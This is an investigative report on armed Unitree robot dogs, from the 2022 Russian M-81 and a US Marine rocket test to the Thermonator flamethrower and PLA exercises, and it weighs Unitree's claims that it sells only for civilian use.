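# Armed Unitree robot dogs and the company's response

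## The robots, and the grenade-launcher dog at a Russian arms fair in 2022

Unitree Robotics, a company in Hangzhou, in eastern China, makes robot dogs for research, teaching, inspection work and play. It sells them for far less than its Western rivals charge. Since 2022, private inventors, an American flamethrower maker, US Marines and China's army, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have put weapons on Unitree's robots or on robots very like them. Unitree says it builds for civilians. How convincing that response is depends on details that the viral clips tend to obscure, such as which robot was used, who armed it, whether the weapon fired, and whether a person decided to fire it.

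Wang Xingxing founded Unitree in 2016, at 26. In 2025 it sold more than 18,000 robot dogs, and investors valued it at about $9 billion when it went public in Shanghai in August 2026. That same week Martina (2026), in *How US military funding propelled China’s robot dogs*, reported for Reuters that Unitree had based its most successful models on research funded by the US Army and other American military programmes. Ben Katz, who helped develop a robot called Mini Cheetah at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Reuters that Unitree's Go series had almost identical dimensions to Mini Cheetah's, "to the millimeter". The American researchers had published their findings openly, and Martina found nothing underhanded in Unitree's use of them.

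### Three models and what they carry

Three Unitree models matter for the armed cases. The Go1 (2021) and the Go2 (2023) are small enough for one person to lift. The B1 is an industrial machine about four times as heavy as a Go1.

| Model | Weight | Stated walking payload | Price before tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go1 | 12 kg | 3 to 4 kg (Edu version 5 to 6 kg) | $2,700 to $8,500 at launch |
| Go2 | about 15 kg | about 7 to 8 kg | from $1,600 |
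| B1 | about 50 kg | 20 kg | €63,530 from a German reseller |

Payload here means the weight a robot can carry while walking, and the published figures are inconsistent. Unitree's datasheet for the Go1 lists 3 kg, or 5 kg for the Edu, the version for researchers. Its product page gives about 4 kg and about 6 kg, plus an undefined "limit" of roughly 10 kg. The figures for the B1 vary more. Unitree recommends a load of no more than 20 kg and says the robot can bear 80 kg standing still, while the reseller RBTX advertises a payload of 40 kg in *Unitree - Quadruped robot B1*. The lowest of these numbers is the best starting point for judging whether a robot dog could carry a given weapon.

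Unitree's robot dogs are much cheaper than Spot, the best-known robot dog, made by the American firm Boston Dynamics. When the Go1 came out, IEEE Spectrum compared its $2,700 price with Spot's $74,000. The basic version of the Go2 is cheaper still, listed at $1,600 on Unitree's product page, *New Creature of Embodied AI*.

The robots are easy to buy. Unitree offers a Go2 for $2,800 in its web shop and ships it abroad, asking the buyer for a phone number and an email address. Resellers handle many other sales. The American reseller RobotLAB lists 18 configurations of the Go2, from $2,350 to $32,299. Merchants have also offered the Go1 on AliExpress, the Chinese online marketplace, and private sellers have listed it on eBay.

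### Who steers, and who fires

Under remote control, a person steers the robot and decides when any weapon fires. Autonomy means that the robot does some task without a person directing each step, so the term is informative only when the task is specified. Unitree lists three ways of controlling the Go1: remote control, a "side-follow" mode in which the robot keeps pace with a person carrying a small radio device, and autonomous operation. A Go2 can map an area with its laser scanner and then walk alone along a path its owner marks on the map.

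These features only automate walking. A Go2 with a gun on its back could follow a mapped path by itself while a person with a remote control made every decision about shooting. Unitree advertises that the Go1's cameras can recognise people, which is a step towards finding a target, but aiming at a person would require much more, and neither robot comes with any means of firing a weapon. A video of an armed robot dog walking is therefore weak evidence of who or what controls the trigger.

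### The gun video of July 2022

In July 2022, a clip of a small silver robot dog firing a submachine gun at a shooting range appeared on Twitter and drew more than five million views within days (Futurism, 2022). It was the first armed robot dog of this kind to reach a mass audience. The War Zone's *This Submachine Gun-Equipped Robot Dog Goes Full John Wick At Shooting Range* (2022) traced the clip to Alexander Atamanov, a Russian-born inventor with a personal-aviation company in California, who had posted it on YouTube that March.

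The robot looked extremely similar to a Unitree model then on sale for about $3,000, though the identification is based only on its appearance. It wore a patch like those of some Russian special forces units, and Atamanov had posed with a seemingly identical robot in Moscow in February. Neither fact shows that it was a military project, since patches are easy to get and The War Zone could not establish where Atamanov had filmed the video.

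Motherboard reporters, quoted in Slashdot's *Robot Dog Not So Cute With Submachine Gun Strapped To Its Back*, saw the barrel climb as the gun fired and the robot struggle to regain its balance. They did not know what was controlling the shots. The War Zone thought the robot was a basic remote-controlled model, which is likelier because nothing in the clip requires more advanced technology.

Video bloggers who armed a Go1 also found that it could fall over from recoil, or just from the weight of a firearm, and that it did worst with an assault rifle, according to The Insider's *Chinese home bot passed off as combat robodog at Russia's Army 2022* (2022).

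In late July, Unitree said on Twitter that it opposed any modification or conduct that could hurt people, and that it made and sold only civilian products, as The Register reported in *Russian military uses Chinese drones and bots in combat, over manufacturers' protests* (2022). It had to repeat this statement less than three weeks later.

### The M-81

Russia's Defence Ministry held its Army-2022 arms fair at Patriot Park in Kubinka, outside Moscow. On the opening day, 15 August, the state news agency RIA Novosti released video of a robot dog in a close-fitting black cloth suit with an RPG-26 on its back. The RPG-26 is a disposable anti-tank rocket launcher that Russian infantry carry by hand. The exhibitor, a little-known engineering company called Machine Intellect or Intellect Machine in English-language reports, named the system the M-81.

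The company claimed to RIA Novosti that in combat the M-81 could aim and shoot, carry weapons and ammunition, designate targets, patrol and stand guard. It said the robot could also scout, walk through rubble and deliver medicine in an emergency zone.

At the fair, the robot only walked forwards and backwards, turned, bent and lay down. The Defense Post's *Russia Unveils Rocket-Launching Robot Dog* (2022) reported that there was no weapons demonstration. Even the Russian state outlet RT, whose *Robot dog wields grenade launcher at Russian army expo* (2022) credited the machine with "precision firing", described the launcher as unloaded. RT also wrote that the robot was following its owner's commands and "occasionally aiming", but any robot with a launcher on its back will sometimes appear to aim as it bends and turns.

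White (2022), in *Russia’s Killer Robot ‘Dog’ Is Made in China, Available for $2,700 Online*, questioned why the launcher would need sights if the robot did the aiming. Iron sights are meant for a person looking from behind the weapon. A remote operator could in principle aim using a camera that looks through an optical sight, but The War Zone's *Russia’s Rocket-Toting Robot Dog Is Chinese, For Sale On Alibaba* (2022) could not determine whether the device beside the launcher was more than an ordinary small-arms scope, or whether the weapon could be aimed remotely at all. The demonstration showed no sign of autonomy in choosing or engaging a target.

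Within a day, several outlets had identified the robot under the black suit as a Go1. The Insider cited its octagonal head and front cameras, which were visible through the cover. The War Zone cited the position of the cameras, the silver colour and the overall proportions. Overt Defense's *Russia’s New Robot Dog, M-81, is Based on a Commercial Chinese Robot* (2022) matched it to a listing on AliExpress. The outlets all identified the robot by eye, and nobody published a serial number or a picture of it without the suit.

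The developer's own account largely supports the identification of the robot as a Unitree Go1. Roscoe (2022) reported on the day of the unveiling that the developer said it had assembled the equipment with Chinese technology. RT reported that the prototype consisted mainly of Chinese components and had cost nearly 1 million rubles, then about $16,000, and that the company hoped to start production in Russia. RT did not name the Go1. The Moscow Times (2022) reported that the developer had not commented on the likeness, and that its spokesperson had attributed the robot's doglike form to "bionics", the borrowing of structures and mechanics from animals.

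The price invites a comparison. At $16,000 the M-81 cost almost six times as much as the cheapest Go1 and nearly twice as much as the Edu. Added equipment, import costs or a generous margin could each account for some of the gap, and the reports contain no breakdown. (The Moscow Times and The Defense Post also mention Go1s on AliExpress for $420. Overt Defense and The Insider put the price at $2,700 or more, and the lower figure is hard to believe for a whole robot.)

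The Insider leaned towards the view that the M-81 was a fraud rather than a rough first draft. It found in the state register that the company dated from April 2022, four months before the fair, and had its address in an ordinary apartment building in St Petersburg. It also found that the company's head had previously run several firms that the tax service liquidated as non-functioning. Overt Defense allowed that the Go1 might only be a testbed for a future Russian system. The talk of a prototype and of future Russian production fits that possibility, but the suit is harder to explain, because a developer who is open about using a Chinese testbed has no obvious reason to cover it.

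### Could a Go1 carry the launcher?

The Insider argued that the robot could not carry the launcher with a live round. It put the weight of a loaded RPG-26 at 4.7 kg and the robot's payload at 3 kg. The Moscow Times gave the loaded launcher's weight as "up to 3 kilograms", and the specifications support the lower figure. Modern Firearms' *RPG-26 rocket-propelled antitank grenade (Russia)* lists a complete weight of 2.9 kg, just within the payload, and the weapon leaves the factory with its rocket already inside. The rocket alone weighs 1.8 kg. Adding that to 2.9 kg gives exactly 4.7 kg, so the higher figure very probably counts the rocket twice.

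With the right weight the sum looks like this:

- On the datasheet's payload of 3 kg, a loaded launcher leaves 0.1 kg to spare, for the mount, the sight and the cloth suit together. That is next to nothing.
- On the product page's figure of about 4 kg, it leaves about 1.1 kg.
- On the Edu version's 5 to 6 kg, it leaves between 2.1 and 3.1 kg.

White, using figures from Unitree's website, similarly concluded that the Go1 could carry the launcher, "but just barely". The robot at the exhibition may have been carrying less weight. If "unloaded" meant a tube with no rocket in it, the launcher weighed only about 1.1 kg. It could also have been an inert dummy of full weight, and it is unclear from the reports which it was.

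Being able to carry a launcher does not mean a robot can fire one. The gun video is a poor guide to this, because a rocket launcher of this type is open at the rear and pushes back far less than a gun. The War Zone called its recoil relatively mild, so a Go1 might stay on its feet. But The War Zone was still unsure whether the robot could withstand the shock, and Machine Intellect offered no test to show that it could.

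Even if the Go1 could fire the weapon successfully, it would have been poorly suited to combat. Unitree says it runs for one to two hours per charge. The Russian importer advised customers to walk it only "in sunny weather" because it was poorly protected against damp and dust, and The Insider reported that hackers had found a way to immobilise it by radio with a cheap handheld device. A larger, tougher robot would avoid several of these problems, and Unitree was already showing one, the B1, that summer.

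Almost all coverage of the M-81 dates from August 2022. Those reports contain no record of a shot fired, a military buyer or the start of production in Russia. Four years later, Martina's Reuters survey of armed Unitree robots covered Chinese and American examples but not the M-81. That is weak evidence that the project did not advance, and it does not rule out less publicized work by the same company or others in Russia.

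### Unitree's reply

On 16 August, the day after the unveiling, Unitree's co-founder Chen Li told the *South China Morning Post* that all of the company's products were for civilians and that it did not support any military-related applications (*Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report*, 2022). Chen said Unitree was not aware of any such use in Russia and could not trace where this Go1 had come from, a problem it blamed on resellers.

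The part about tracing is believable, within limits. A manufacturer knows which resellers it sells to but may never learn who the final customer is. White found several Go1s on eBay for about $5,000, one of them apparently in Connecticut, and no maker can follow a robot through sales like those. Nothing in the reporting suggests that Unitree supplied Machine Intellect or knew of its plans.

But a company also chooses its resellers. The Register objected that, if Unitree meant what it said, it did not seem to be vetting its customers properly, since a similar robot had appeared with a gun only the month before. The Insider had found a Russian shop, Robosobaka, that openly sold the Go1 and whose parent company was a major supplier of computers to the Interior Ministry. No evidence links the shop to the M-81, but it was an obvious place for Unitree to start asking questions. The published part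 of Chen's reply does not mention an inquiry.

Unitree had also done little to discourage such uses beforehand. The Independent's *Russian robot dog armed with rockets appears to be modified Chinese pet* (2022) found no safeguard against arming its robots, only a warning that the warranty would not cover damage from "unauthorised modification". Boston Dynamics, by contrast, barred its customers from using Spot as a weapon or fitting it to hold one, and cut off updates and repairs for anyone who did. Two months later, Unitree and five other manufacturers signed the 2022 pledge against weaponizing robots.

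## A drone-dropped gun robot, a US Marine test and a flamethrower on sale

### The rooftop clip of October 2022

In the same month as the pledge, a one-minute video of another armed robot dog, this time from China, went viral. In it, a large drone carries the folded robot beneath it to a city rooftop, puts it down and flies off. The robot then unfolds, stands up and walks around the roof with a machine gun on its back.

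The video seems to have come from Kestrel Defense, a private Chinese military contractor. A verified account called "Kestrel Defense Blood-Wing" posted it on 3 October on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, according to Business Insider's *China is going full 'Black Mirror,' showing off a robot dog* (2022). The caption claimed that drones could drop "war dogs" behind enemy lines for surprise attacks, or onto a roof to support troops attacking the building from the ground.

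Kestrel had been posting similar material for months. In June it published photos of robot dogs carrying infantry rifles and smoke grenade launchers. According to Task & Purpose's *This video of a drone airdropping an armed robot dog*, in August it released a video of one launching loitering munitions, which are small drones that circle before diving on a target. So Kestrel most likely armed the rooftop robot itself, although it did not say who built what.

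The War Zone's *China Pairs Armed Robot Dogs With Drones That Can Drop Them Anywhere* identified the gun, from its appearance alone, as a QBB-97, a Chinese light machine gun. Nobody who described the clip mentioned the gun firing, which leaves a major question about whether the robot could handle the recoil. The much less powerful submachine gun in Atamanov's video had knocked a robot dog back a few steps. The War Zone could not tell whether the footage came from a military exercise or a staged demonstration.

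It is also unclear who was controlling the robot. The War Zone thought it needed operators with a direct line of sight to it, but noted that no technical specifications were public. Standing up and walking around a flat roof would not require autonomy. Samuel Bendett, who studies unmanned systems at the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research institute, told Task & Purpose that such robots were experimental and could prove "very brittle in actual combat". Bendett thought the real test would be constant fire and heavy radio interference, which promotional videos do not include.

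No outlet identified the robot as a Unitree model. Gizmodo's *Viral Video Shows China’s Gun-Toting Robot Dog Getting Dropped Off by Drone* compared it to Boston Dynamics' Spot. A robotics forum post titled *We need to talk about ROSM, RTK, WMI, GVSC, Weaponization* called it a Jueying Lite, made by DeepRobotics, another Chinese manufacturer. This passing remark is weak evidence that Unitree did not make the robot, but it is more specific than anything in the press coverage. Robot dogs from different makers look much alike, so a resemblance proves little. The coverage included no comment from Unitree, which had no obvious reason to give one.

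Kestrel was still making such videos four years later. In October 2026, *Шаг к автономной "стае"* ("A step towards an autonomous pack"), an article in the Russian government's newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, described a new clip from the company's Weibo page, citing Gizmodo. In the clip, a robot dog gets out of an infantry fighting vehicle unaided. The newspaper said soldiers previously had to carry such robots out, and concluded that the machine was now acting autonomously.

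The footage does not prove that conclusion, since someone off camera could have been steering the robot. Even if software was controlling it, the robot was only leaving a vehicle, and the article does not describe it aiming or firing at anything. The article also does not name the robot's maker, and again mentions only that it resembles Boston Dynamics' machines.

### The Marines' "robotic goat"

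On 9 September 2023, US Marines fired a rocket launcher from the back of a robot dog at Twentynine Palms in California, the Marine Corps' largest base. Some sources give later dates, probably because the Marine Corps released its material in stages. Webb's video *U.S. Marines test fire the M72 LAW with a Robotic Goat* (2023) and Marty's photograph of the same title (2023) both list 9 September as the recording date, but the video went online on 27 September and the photograph on 17 October. The official news release, Bray's *Marines test emerging technologies at The Combat Center* (2023), published on 19 October, confirms the September date.

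The testers came from a training group at the base and from the Office of Naval Research, the US Navy's science agency. They called the robot a "robotic goat" and the test a proof of concept. First Lieutenant Aaron Safadi, who ran the group's emerging technology section, told Bray that a Marine normally has to hold the launcher and work its safety catches by hand. With a remote trigger, the Marine could stay behind cover while the robot took the weapon closer to the target.

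By that account, a person decides when to fire, and nothing in Safadi's description implies that software found or attacked the targets. According to the official captions, the goat was testing its ability to "acquire and prosecute targets". In military usage, that phrase means finding and attacking something, whether or not the robot chooses the target.

The weapon was an M72, a light anti-tank launcher that is roughly the American counterpart of the RPG-26. The Marine Corps did not specify the version. The War Zone's *Marines Test Fire Robot Dog Armed With Rocket Launcher* concluded from the pictures that the Marines probably fired the M72AS, a reusable trainer that uses a 21 mm rocket instead of the combat weapon's 66 mm anti-tank rocket.

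Air Force Times' *Watch Marines fire rocket from creepy robot goat available on Amazon* (2023) described the robot standing up and walking around in the official video. The robot fires from a fixed position, with sandbags on either side for safety. The War Zone saw no problem with the shot.

The test partly resolves a doubt left by the M-81 a year earlier, since a Go1 can evidently survive the launch of a small rocket from its back. It does not show whether the robot could survive launching a full-size one, or stop on rough ground and fire accurately without sandbags beside it. Neither Bray nor The War Zone reported whether the rocket hit a target.

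The robot was again identified only by its appearance, but the identification is firmer than in the Russian case because the Marine Corps published clear pictures of an uncovered machine. Its release and captions did not name the manufacturer. The War Zone identified the robot as a Go1, and Air Force Times did so more cautiously. Both noted that anyone could buy one on Amazon, though how the Marines acquired theirs has not been reported.

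American forces already used unarmed robot dogs from Ghost Robotics, an American firm, mainly for scouting and guard duty. In October 2021, that company and the gunmaker SWORD International exhibited one with a rifle at an army trade show in Washington. Task & Purpose considered it the first public example of a weapon formally attached to a robot dog. The War Zone rated the Ghost Robotics machine as much more advanced than the Go1, but the Go1's low price makes it less of a loss if it breaks in a first trial with live rockets.

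The War Zone thought the goat was unlikely to enter service in that form. Neither The War Zone nor Air Force Times reported any contact between the Marines and Unitree.

### The Thermonator

In 2023 Throwflame, an Ohio company that sells flamethrowers to the public, announced the Thermonator, a robot dog with one of the company's ARC flamethrowers on its back, and opened a waiting list for buyers. Gizmodo Australia reported that the robot appeared to be a Go1 and attributed the choice to Boston Dynamics' strict licence terms for Spot.

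Gizmodo Australia also gave the total weight as close to 60 pounds (27 kg), which is hard to believe because it implies a load several times the Go1's payload. New Atlas noted that Throwflame had moved to the newer Go2 by the time sales began in April 2024. The advertised weight was now 37 pounds (about 17 kg), only about 2 kg more than a Go2 alone. The robot can easily carry that extra weight, although the advertised figure may leave out the fuel.

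The Thermonator cost $9,420 at launch. It throws burning gasoline or napalm about 30 feet (9 metres) and runs for about an hour on its battery, according to Thubron, in *You can now worry your friends with this $9,420 flamethrower-equipped robot dog*. An operator steers it over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, watches through its camera and aims with a laser. heise online's *Thermonator* used the phrase "autonomous robot dog" in its headline but described an operator aiming by hand, so any autonomy is limited to walking.

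Throwflame does not advertise the Thermonator as a weapon. The uses it names are:

- controlling and preventing wildfires, for example by setting counterfires
- managing farmland and clearing dead vegetation for conservation
- removing snow and ice
- entertainment and special effects

Some of these uses are reasonable. People do burn fields and undergrowth deliberately, and a remote-controlled machine would let them stand further from the flames. But the launch coverage did not name any fire service or farm that had bought one, and Throwflame also appeared to be courting military customers. The War Zone's *Meet The Flamethrowing Robodog Named Thermonator* reported that the company's website offered bulk discounts to anyone who needed a "Wolfpack", above images of the US military's service branches and a note on arms export controls. The War Zone asked Throwflame whether it had been in touch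 with any armed force, but had not received an answer by the time it published.

Most of the criticism came from journalists, and a lot of it was joking. New Atlas counted the Thermonator among the "frankly dangerous" uses of robot dogs. Thubron joked that it was reassuring that most Americans could buy one without a background check or a waiting period. The War Zone was more serious, and expected something like the Thermonator to reach a battlefield before long. Armies have used flamethrowers against trenches and bunkers since the German army introduced them in 1911.

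### Where Americans may own one

The US rules that apply to the Thermonator concern its flamethrower, which is subject to very little federal regulation. Mintz's *Are “Personal Flamethrowers” Under the Jurisdiction of the CPSC?* (2015) quotes a spokesperson's statement that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives does not regulate flamethrowers because they are not firearms. The first consumer models were then coming onto the market, and the mayor of Warren, Michigan, wanted to ban them locally as unacceptably dangerous. The head of one manufacturer replied that owning a product should not be an offence and that safety was a matter of education. The federal position seems not to have changed. As of April 2026, the retailer OpticsPlanet told customers that flamethrowers were federally legal, with Maryland and California as the main exceptions.

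Maryland bans flamethrowers. The Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Law §4–501* lists them with bombs and grenades as a type of "destructive device". Anyone who knowingly possesses, sells or uses one commits a felony under *Criminal Law §4–503* and faces up to 25 years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. Thubron wrote that Marylanders could own a Thermonator if they held a federal firearms licence. Section 4–503 contains no such exception, so any exception must be elsewhere in the law.

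The California Legislature's *Health and Safety Code section 12750* covers any transportable device designed to throw a burning stream of liquid at least 10 feet. Using or possessing one requires a permit from the State Fire Marshal, according to the summary attached to the Legislature's *AB 1196* (2007). Under section 12761, an owner without a permit risks jail or prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. Throwflame responded by shipping the Thermonator to California with a smaller nozzle that shortens the flame. If the flame stays under 10 feet, the owner needs no permit under these sections.

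The Thermonator was still for sale in mid-2026. OpticsPlanet's product page *Throwflame Thermonator Flamethrower*, last updated on 8 July, listed it for $8,850, down from $9,420. Two people the shop labels "verified owners" had commented there that spring. One recommended it for barbecuing chicken, in reply to a shopper who asked why the product existed. The comments suggest that a few people have bought it, but there are no public sales figures.

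### Unitree's part

Kestrel, the Marines and Throwflame armed the same class of robot, in two countries, and there is no sign that a robot maker helped any of them. In the two American cases, the Marines supplied their own launcher and remote trigger, and Throwflame had been making flamethrowers for years. Both needed only a cheap machine from Unitree that could walk with a few kilograms on its back.

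After the M-81 appeared, Unitree's defence was that it had not known and could not trace the robot. That defence would also be plausible for the Marines' test, which may have involved a single Go1. It is much weaker for the Thermonator, which Throwflame has sold openly under its own brand since April 2024 and which requires another Go2 for every unit. Unitree has had more than two years to ask where those robots were going, though the coverage does not establish whether Throwflame buys them from Unitree or from a reseller, and includes no comment from Unitree.

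## China's army and armed Unitree robots, 2024 to 2026

### Golden Dragon 2024

In May 2024, the PLA took rifle-carrying robot dogs to Golden Dragon, its annual exercise with Cambodia's forces. More than 2,000 troops took part, including 760 from China. On 16 May, the opening day, Chinese soldiers showed the robots to officers and journalists at a training centre in Kampong Chhnang province. AFP's *China shows off robot 'dogs of war' in Cambodia drills* (2024) reported that the handlers made the robots walk but did not fire the rifles.

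Nine days later, on 25 May, the state broadcaster, China Central Television (CCTV), showed the shooting in a report of just under two minutes. CCTV+, its agency for foreign broadcasters, published the script as *Robot dog highlighted at China-Cambodia joint military exercise* (2024). Two robots appear in the report. The smaller one weighed 15 kg, carried no gun and could run for two to four hours. It scouted a mock battlefield and sent back live pictures of obstacles such as wire fences and old tyres. The larger one weighed about 50 kg and had a rifle on its back, which Global Times' *PLA's robot dogs demonstrate capabilities at China-Cambodia joint drills* (2024) identified as a QBZ-95, a Chinese assault rifle.

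In the main scene, soldiers attacked a building where mock terrorists were hiding. According to The Washington Times (2024), soldiers blasted the door open, and the robot then went in and fired at targets representing the terrorists, although Global Times' wording suggests that the robot itself broke into the building. Chen Wei, one of the soldiers, told CCTV that the robot could replace a human team member in scouting, identifying the enemy and striking.

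The armed robot advanced under an operator's control. CCTV described only the small scout as autonomous, saying it could plan its own route, avoid obstacles and approach a target. Even the scout was steered by a soldier with a remote control in the street drill, according to Global Times. Chen's remark about identifying the enemy leaves unclear whether the armed robot picked its own targets or a soldier did so through its camera. None of the reports describes how the weapon was triggered, but a person was probably firing it, since a person was already driving the robot.

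CNN (2024) noted that CCTV had shown rifle-armed robot dogs before Golden Dragon, at a November 2023 exercise in China with troops from Cambodia, Laos, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam. The robots were due back in Cambodia in 2025, according to The Nation's *Robot combat dogs returning for ‘Golden Dragon 2025’* (2025).

### Which robot carried the rifle

Press reports disagreed about the armed robot's model. A Guardian article, republished as AOL's *Meet the Chinese army’s latest weapon*, called it a Go2. Kharon, an investigative firm, called it a B1 in a report of July 2025. The weights that CCTV gave point clearly to the B1:

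| Robot in the video | CCTV's figures | Closest Unitree model |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed scout | 15 kg, 2 to 4 hours per charge | Go2: about 15 kg, about 2 to 4 hours |
| Robot with the rifle | about 50 kg, no battery figure | B1: about 50 kg |

The scout's figures match Unitree's specifications for the Go2 so closely that CCTV may have copied them. The armed robot weighed more than three times as much as a Go2, a difference too large to be the weight of a rifle. A rifle is also well within the walking payload Unitree gives for the B1.

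The mistake arose because the video cuts between the two machines, and several outlets described them as a single robot that both hopped about and fired a gun. The same confusion weakens the best evidence that the armed robot was Unitree's, which is that the Guardian and the Financial Times, in a report republished by the NZ Herald, both reported seeing the company's name on its side. The Financial Times described one robot that jumped, came to heel and led the infantry, so the name could have been on the Go2 alone. The weight and Kharon's identification still make it very likely that the armed robot was a B1.

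In its reply to the Financial Times, Unitree did not dispute that the robots were its own. It said it made its products for civilian use, did not sell them to China's military and was not involved in deploying them for military purposes. It also said it had no "contractual or business relationship with any military-related parties". The newspaper could not establish how the PLA had obtained the robots.

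That last statement goes further than anything Unitree said about the M-81. If a reseller supplied the army, Unitree could truthfully deny supplying it directly. "Military-related parties" is a much broader category and might include some of Unitree's regular customers.

### Later footage

The firmest identification of an armed Unitree robot in PLA hands comes from "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come", a propaganda video the Chinese military released in April 2025. According to Kharon, the video shows a robot with an automatic rifle on its back running beside soldiers and hitting a target, followed by a close-up of Unitree's Go2 logo. It is unclear from Kharon's account who fired the rifle, or how well such a light robot would hold its aim over repeated shots.

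Three months later, two armed robot dogs performed on the athletics field of the Chongqing Vocational College of Intelligent Engineering, a college the local government had set up with Huawei. One carried a rifle, and the other launched a rocket that set a target on fire as the audience cheered. Kharon identified both as Unitree robots but did not name the models or explain how it recognised them. State media credited students, teachers and a military training team with developing the demonstration, so it is better evidence of what a college can do with a commercial robot than of what army units have.

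The broadest claim concerns China's border with India. Younten (2026), in *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World*, compiled Chinese state media and official army posts and concluded that the PLA had brought modified Go2s and robot wolves into all its major ground formations there since 2024. Robot dogs of some kind do appear throughout the compilation, at altitudes of up to 5,300 metres. Unitree appears much less often. Of the nine events in Younten's table, only two name a Unitree robot, both in Xinjiang in early 2025:

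- In January, Go2s took part in a supply exercise alongside soldiers wearing exoskeletons, which are powered or spring-loaded frames that help people carry loads.
- In March, Go2s did scouting and supply work while a robot wolf carried the rifle.

Neither entry shows an armed Unitree robot. The table also lists an armed robot dog in Tibet in December 2025 and another with a device that projects disorienting sound in April 2026, but it gives no manufacturer for either. Even the January identification is uncertain, because Younten's table lists a Go2 while the text describes "B1-class" robots carrying 25 to 40 kg, several times what a Go2 can carry while walking.

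Reports from the second half of 2026 give even less detail about the hardware. In August, China Military Online's *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026) presented army footage of robot dogs without naming a maker. On 17 November, China.com's military channel published photographs of a 78th Group Army brigade at live-fire practice with gun-carrying robot dogs. Its one-sentence account attributes the shooting to precise remote control and does not name a maker either.

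These robots could be Unitree's or another company's. *China's War Wolves* (Singleton, Burnham and colleagues, 2026), a memo for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, lists several Chinese firms developing robot dogs for military tasks, including DeepRobotics (Yunshenchu in Chinese).

### The robot wolves

Much of the recent PLA footage shows a purpose-built weapon that Chinese media call the "robot wolf". Its maker, Hangzhou-based Wuba Intelligent Technology, is part of China South Industries Group, a state-owned arms conglomerate. The wolf appeared at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024. DefenseMirror's *China Reveals Robot Wolves* (2025) called a 76th Group Army drill in July 2025 its first public deployment, although Younten lists one in the Xinjiang drill that March.

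The Star's *Dogs of war* (2025) reported that CCTV had presented the wolves as an upgrade from earlier robot dogs. That does not mean Wuba based them on a Unitree design, though they may well be an upgrade in the army's equipment. In March 2026, CCTV claimed that the newest version could identify and aim at targets by itself, leaving a human to make the final decision to strike. None of the reports on the PLA's Unitree robots attributes that ability to them.

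The army's armed "robot wolves" are easy to confuse with Unitree's robots. In August 2026, TechRadar's *China outs Nvidia-powered AS2-W quad-wheel 'robot wolf'* reported that an armed version of a new Unitree robot with wheels on its legs had surfaced in that June's exercise with Mongolia. Its only support was a reference to Chinese reports of "similar" platforms. CGTN's *Chinese troops showcase unmanned systems in joint drills with Mongolia* (2026) mentioned armed "robotic wolves". The army's newspaper carried a longer account by Du and Wang (2026), *中蒙“草原伙伴-2026”陆军联合训练见闻* ("Notes from the China–Mongolia 'Steppe Partner 2026' joint army training"), in which robot wolves and drones provide covering fire for a sniper team. Neither of these two accounts mentions a Unitree product.

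In April 2026, Kharon reported a connection between Unitree and Wuba, the wolves' maker, through a Hangzhou transport-data firm called Baweitong. Baweitong signed a cooperation agreement with Wuba in February and released a robot dog for firefighters with Unitree in March. Kharon did not report any agreement between Unitree and Wuba, or any Unitree part or software in a wolf. A shared business partner in the same city is very weak evidence that Unitree does military work.

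The US House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) alleged in a letter to three senior US officials that Unitree had signed a formal partnership that year with Chongqing Jianshe, which the committee named as one of the wolf's developers. It cited a post on the Chinese messaging service WeChat and an article whose title describes the cooperation as "speculation". The committee offered no better evidence in the letter, though some may exist.

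### How the army could have got them

In these reports, no one has traced a robot in PLA footage to a particular sale. The simplest explanation is that the army or one of its contractors bought the robots from a shop or reseller. Resellers handle both the Go2 and industrial machines like the B1, so Unitree may not know who bought either, though it might be expected to know more about B1 buyers.

In a July 2025 study, Kharon looked at universities as another possible route. It examined procurement data from 2018 to May 2025 and found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers held government or military licences for classified defence research and manufacturing. At least five were on American or Canadian export control lists. The customers included the Harbin Institute of Technology and Nanjing University of Aeronautics, two of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities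 that supply the arms industry with research and graduates.

The most suggestive purchase was by North University of China, which has a long history of weapons research. Its documents from December 2022 assigned the Unitree purchase to "weapon science and technology". The House committee's letter cites a tender notice from the same month, whose title refers to a project to develop "Ordnance Science and Technology" as an academic discipline. These records probably describe the same purchase. If so, the label may refer to the department's budget rather than a plan to arm the robot, though a weapons department still bought Unitree equipment.

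Other purchases are more ambiguous. In March 2025, Tongji University, which has bid for PLA contracts, spent $1.15 million on Unitree products, including ten humanoid robots. It said they were for research and teaching, which is plausible because Unitree's robots are popular for research and large engineering universities have many uses for them.

Kharon found no record of a university passing a Unitree robot to an army unit. Tai Ming Cheung, who studies China's defence industry at the University of California San Diego, told Kharon that universities usually serve as research centres and are not directly involved in military production. If so, the university purchases could help explain how Chinese engineers learned to arm and control such robots, but are less likely to explain where soldiers got the ones they took to Cambodia.

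Still, the sales cast doubt on Unitree's denial. A university licensed for classified weapons work seems to be a "military-related party", unless Unitree uses the phrase only for the armed forces and arms manufacturers. In November 2025, The Wire China reported that Unitree had again denied doing business with military-affiliated parties. The company had not answered Kharon's questions about its university customers.

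Austin Wang, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, told Kharon that in March 2025 Beijing tightened its rules on publishing military information. Wang said that if Unitree knew how the PLA used its robots, it could not lawfully disclose the details. The company's denials may still be true, but this restriction makes them weaker evidence.

Two reports suggest more direct dealings with the military. Singleton and colleagues, citing Reuters, write that Chinese military institutions and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, sought robot-dog support services in public tenders "through firms, including Unitree". Their memo does not identify a contract that Unitree won. Younten writes that Unitree confirmed supplying PLA formations through universities. Such an admission would contradict the company's statements in 2024 and 2025, and Kharon, which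 investigated the same university sales, did not report one.

### Military supply without an order

China's government may have done a lot to bring Unitree and the army together, even if Unitree never sold to the army. Its policy of military-civil fusion aims to draw civilian firms, universities and technology into military development. Sun (2026), in *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers*, argues that the policy can do this through ordinary incentives, without an order, a secret contract or the company's consent. Sun therefore accepts that Unitree "isn't really lying" when it calls itself a civilian firm.

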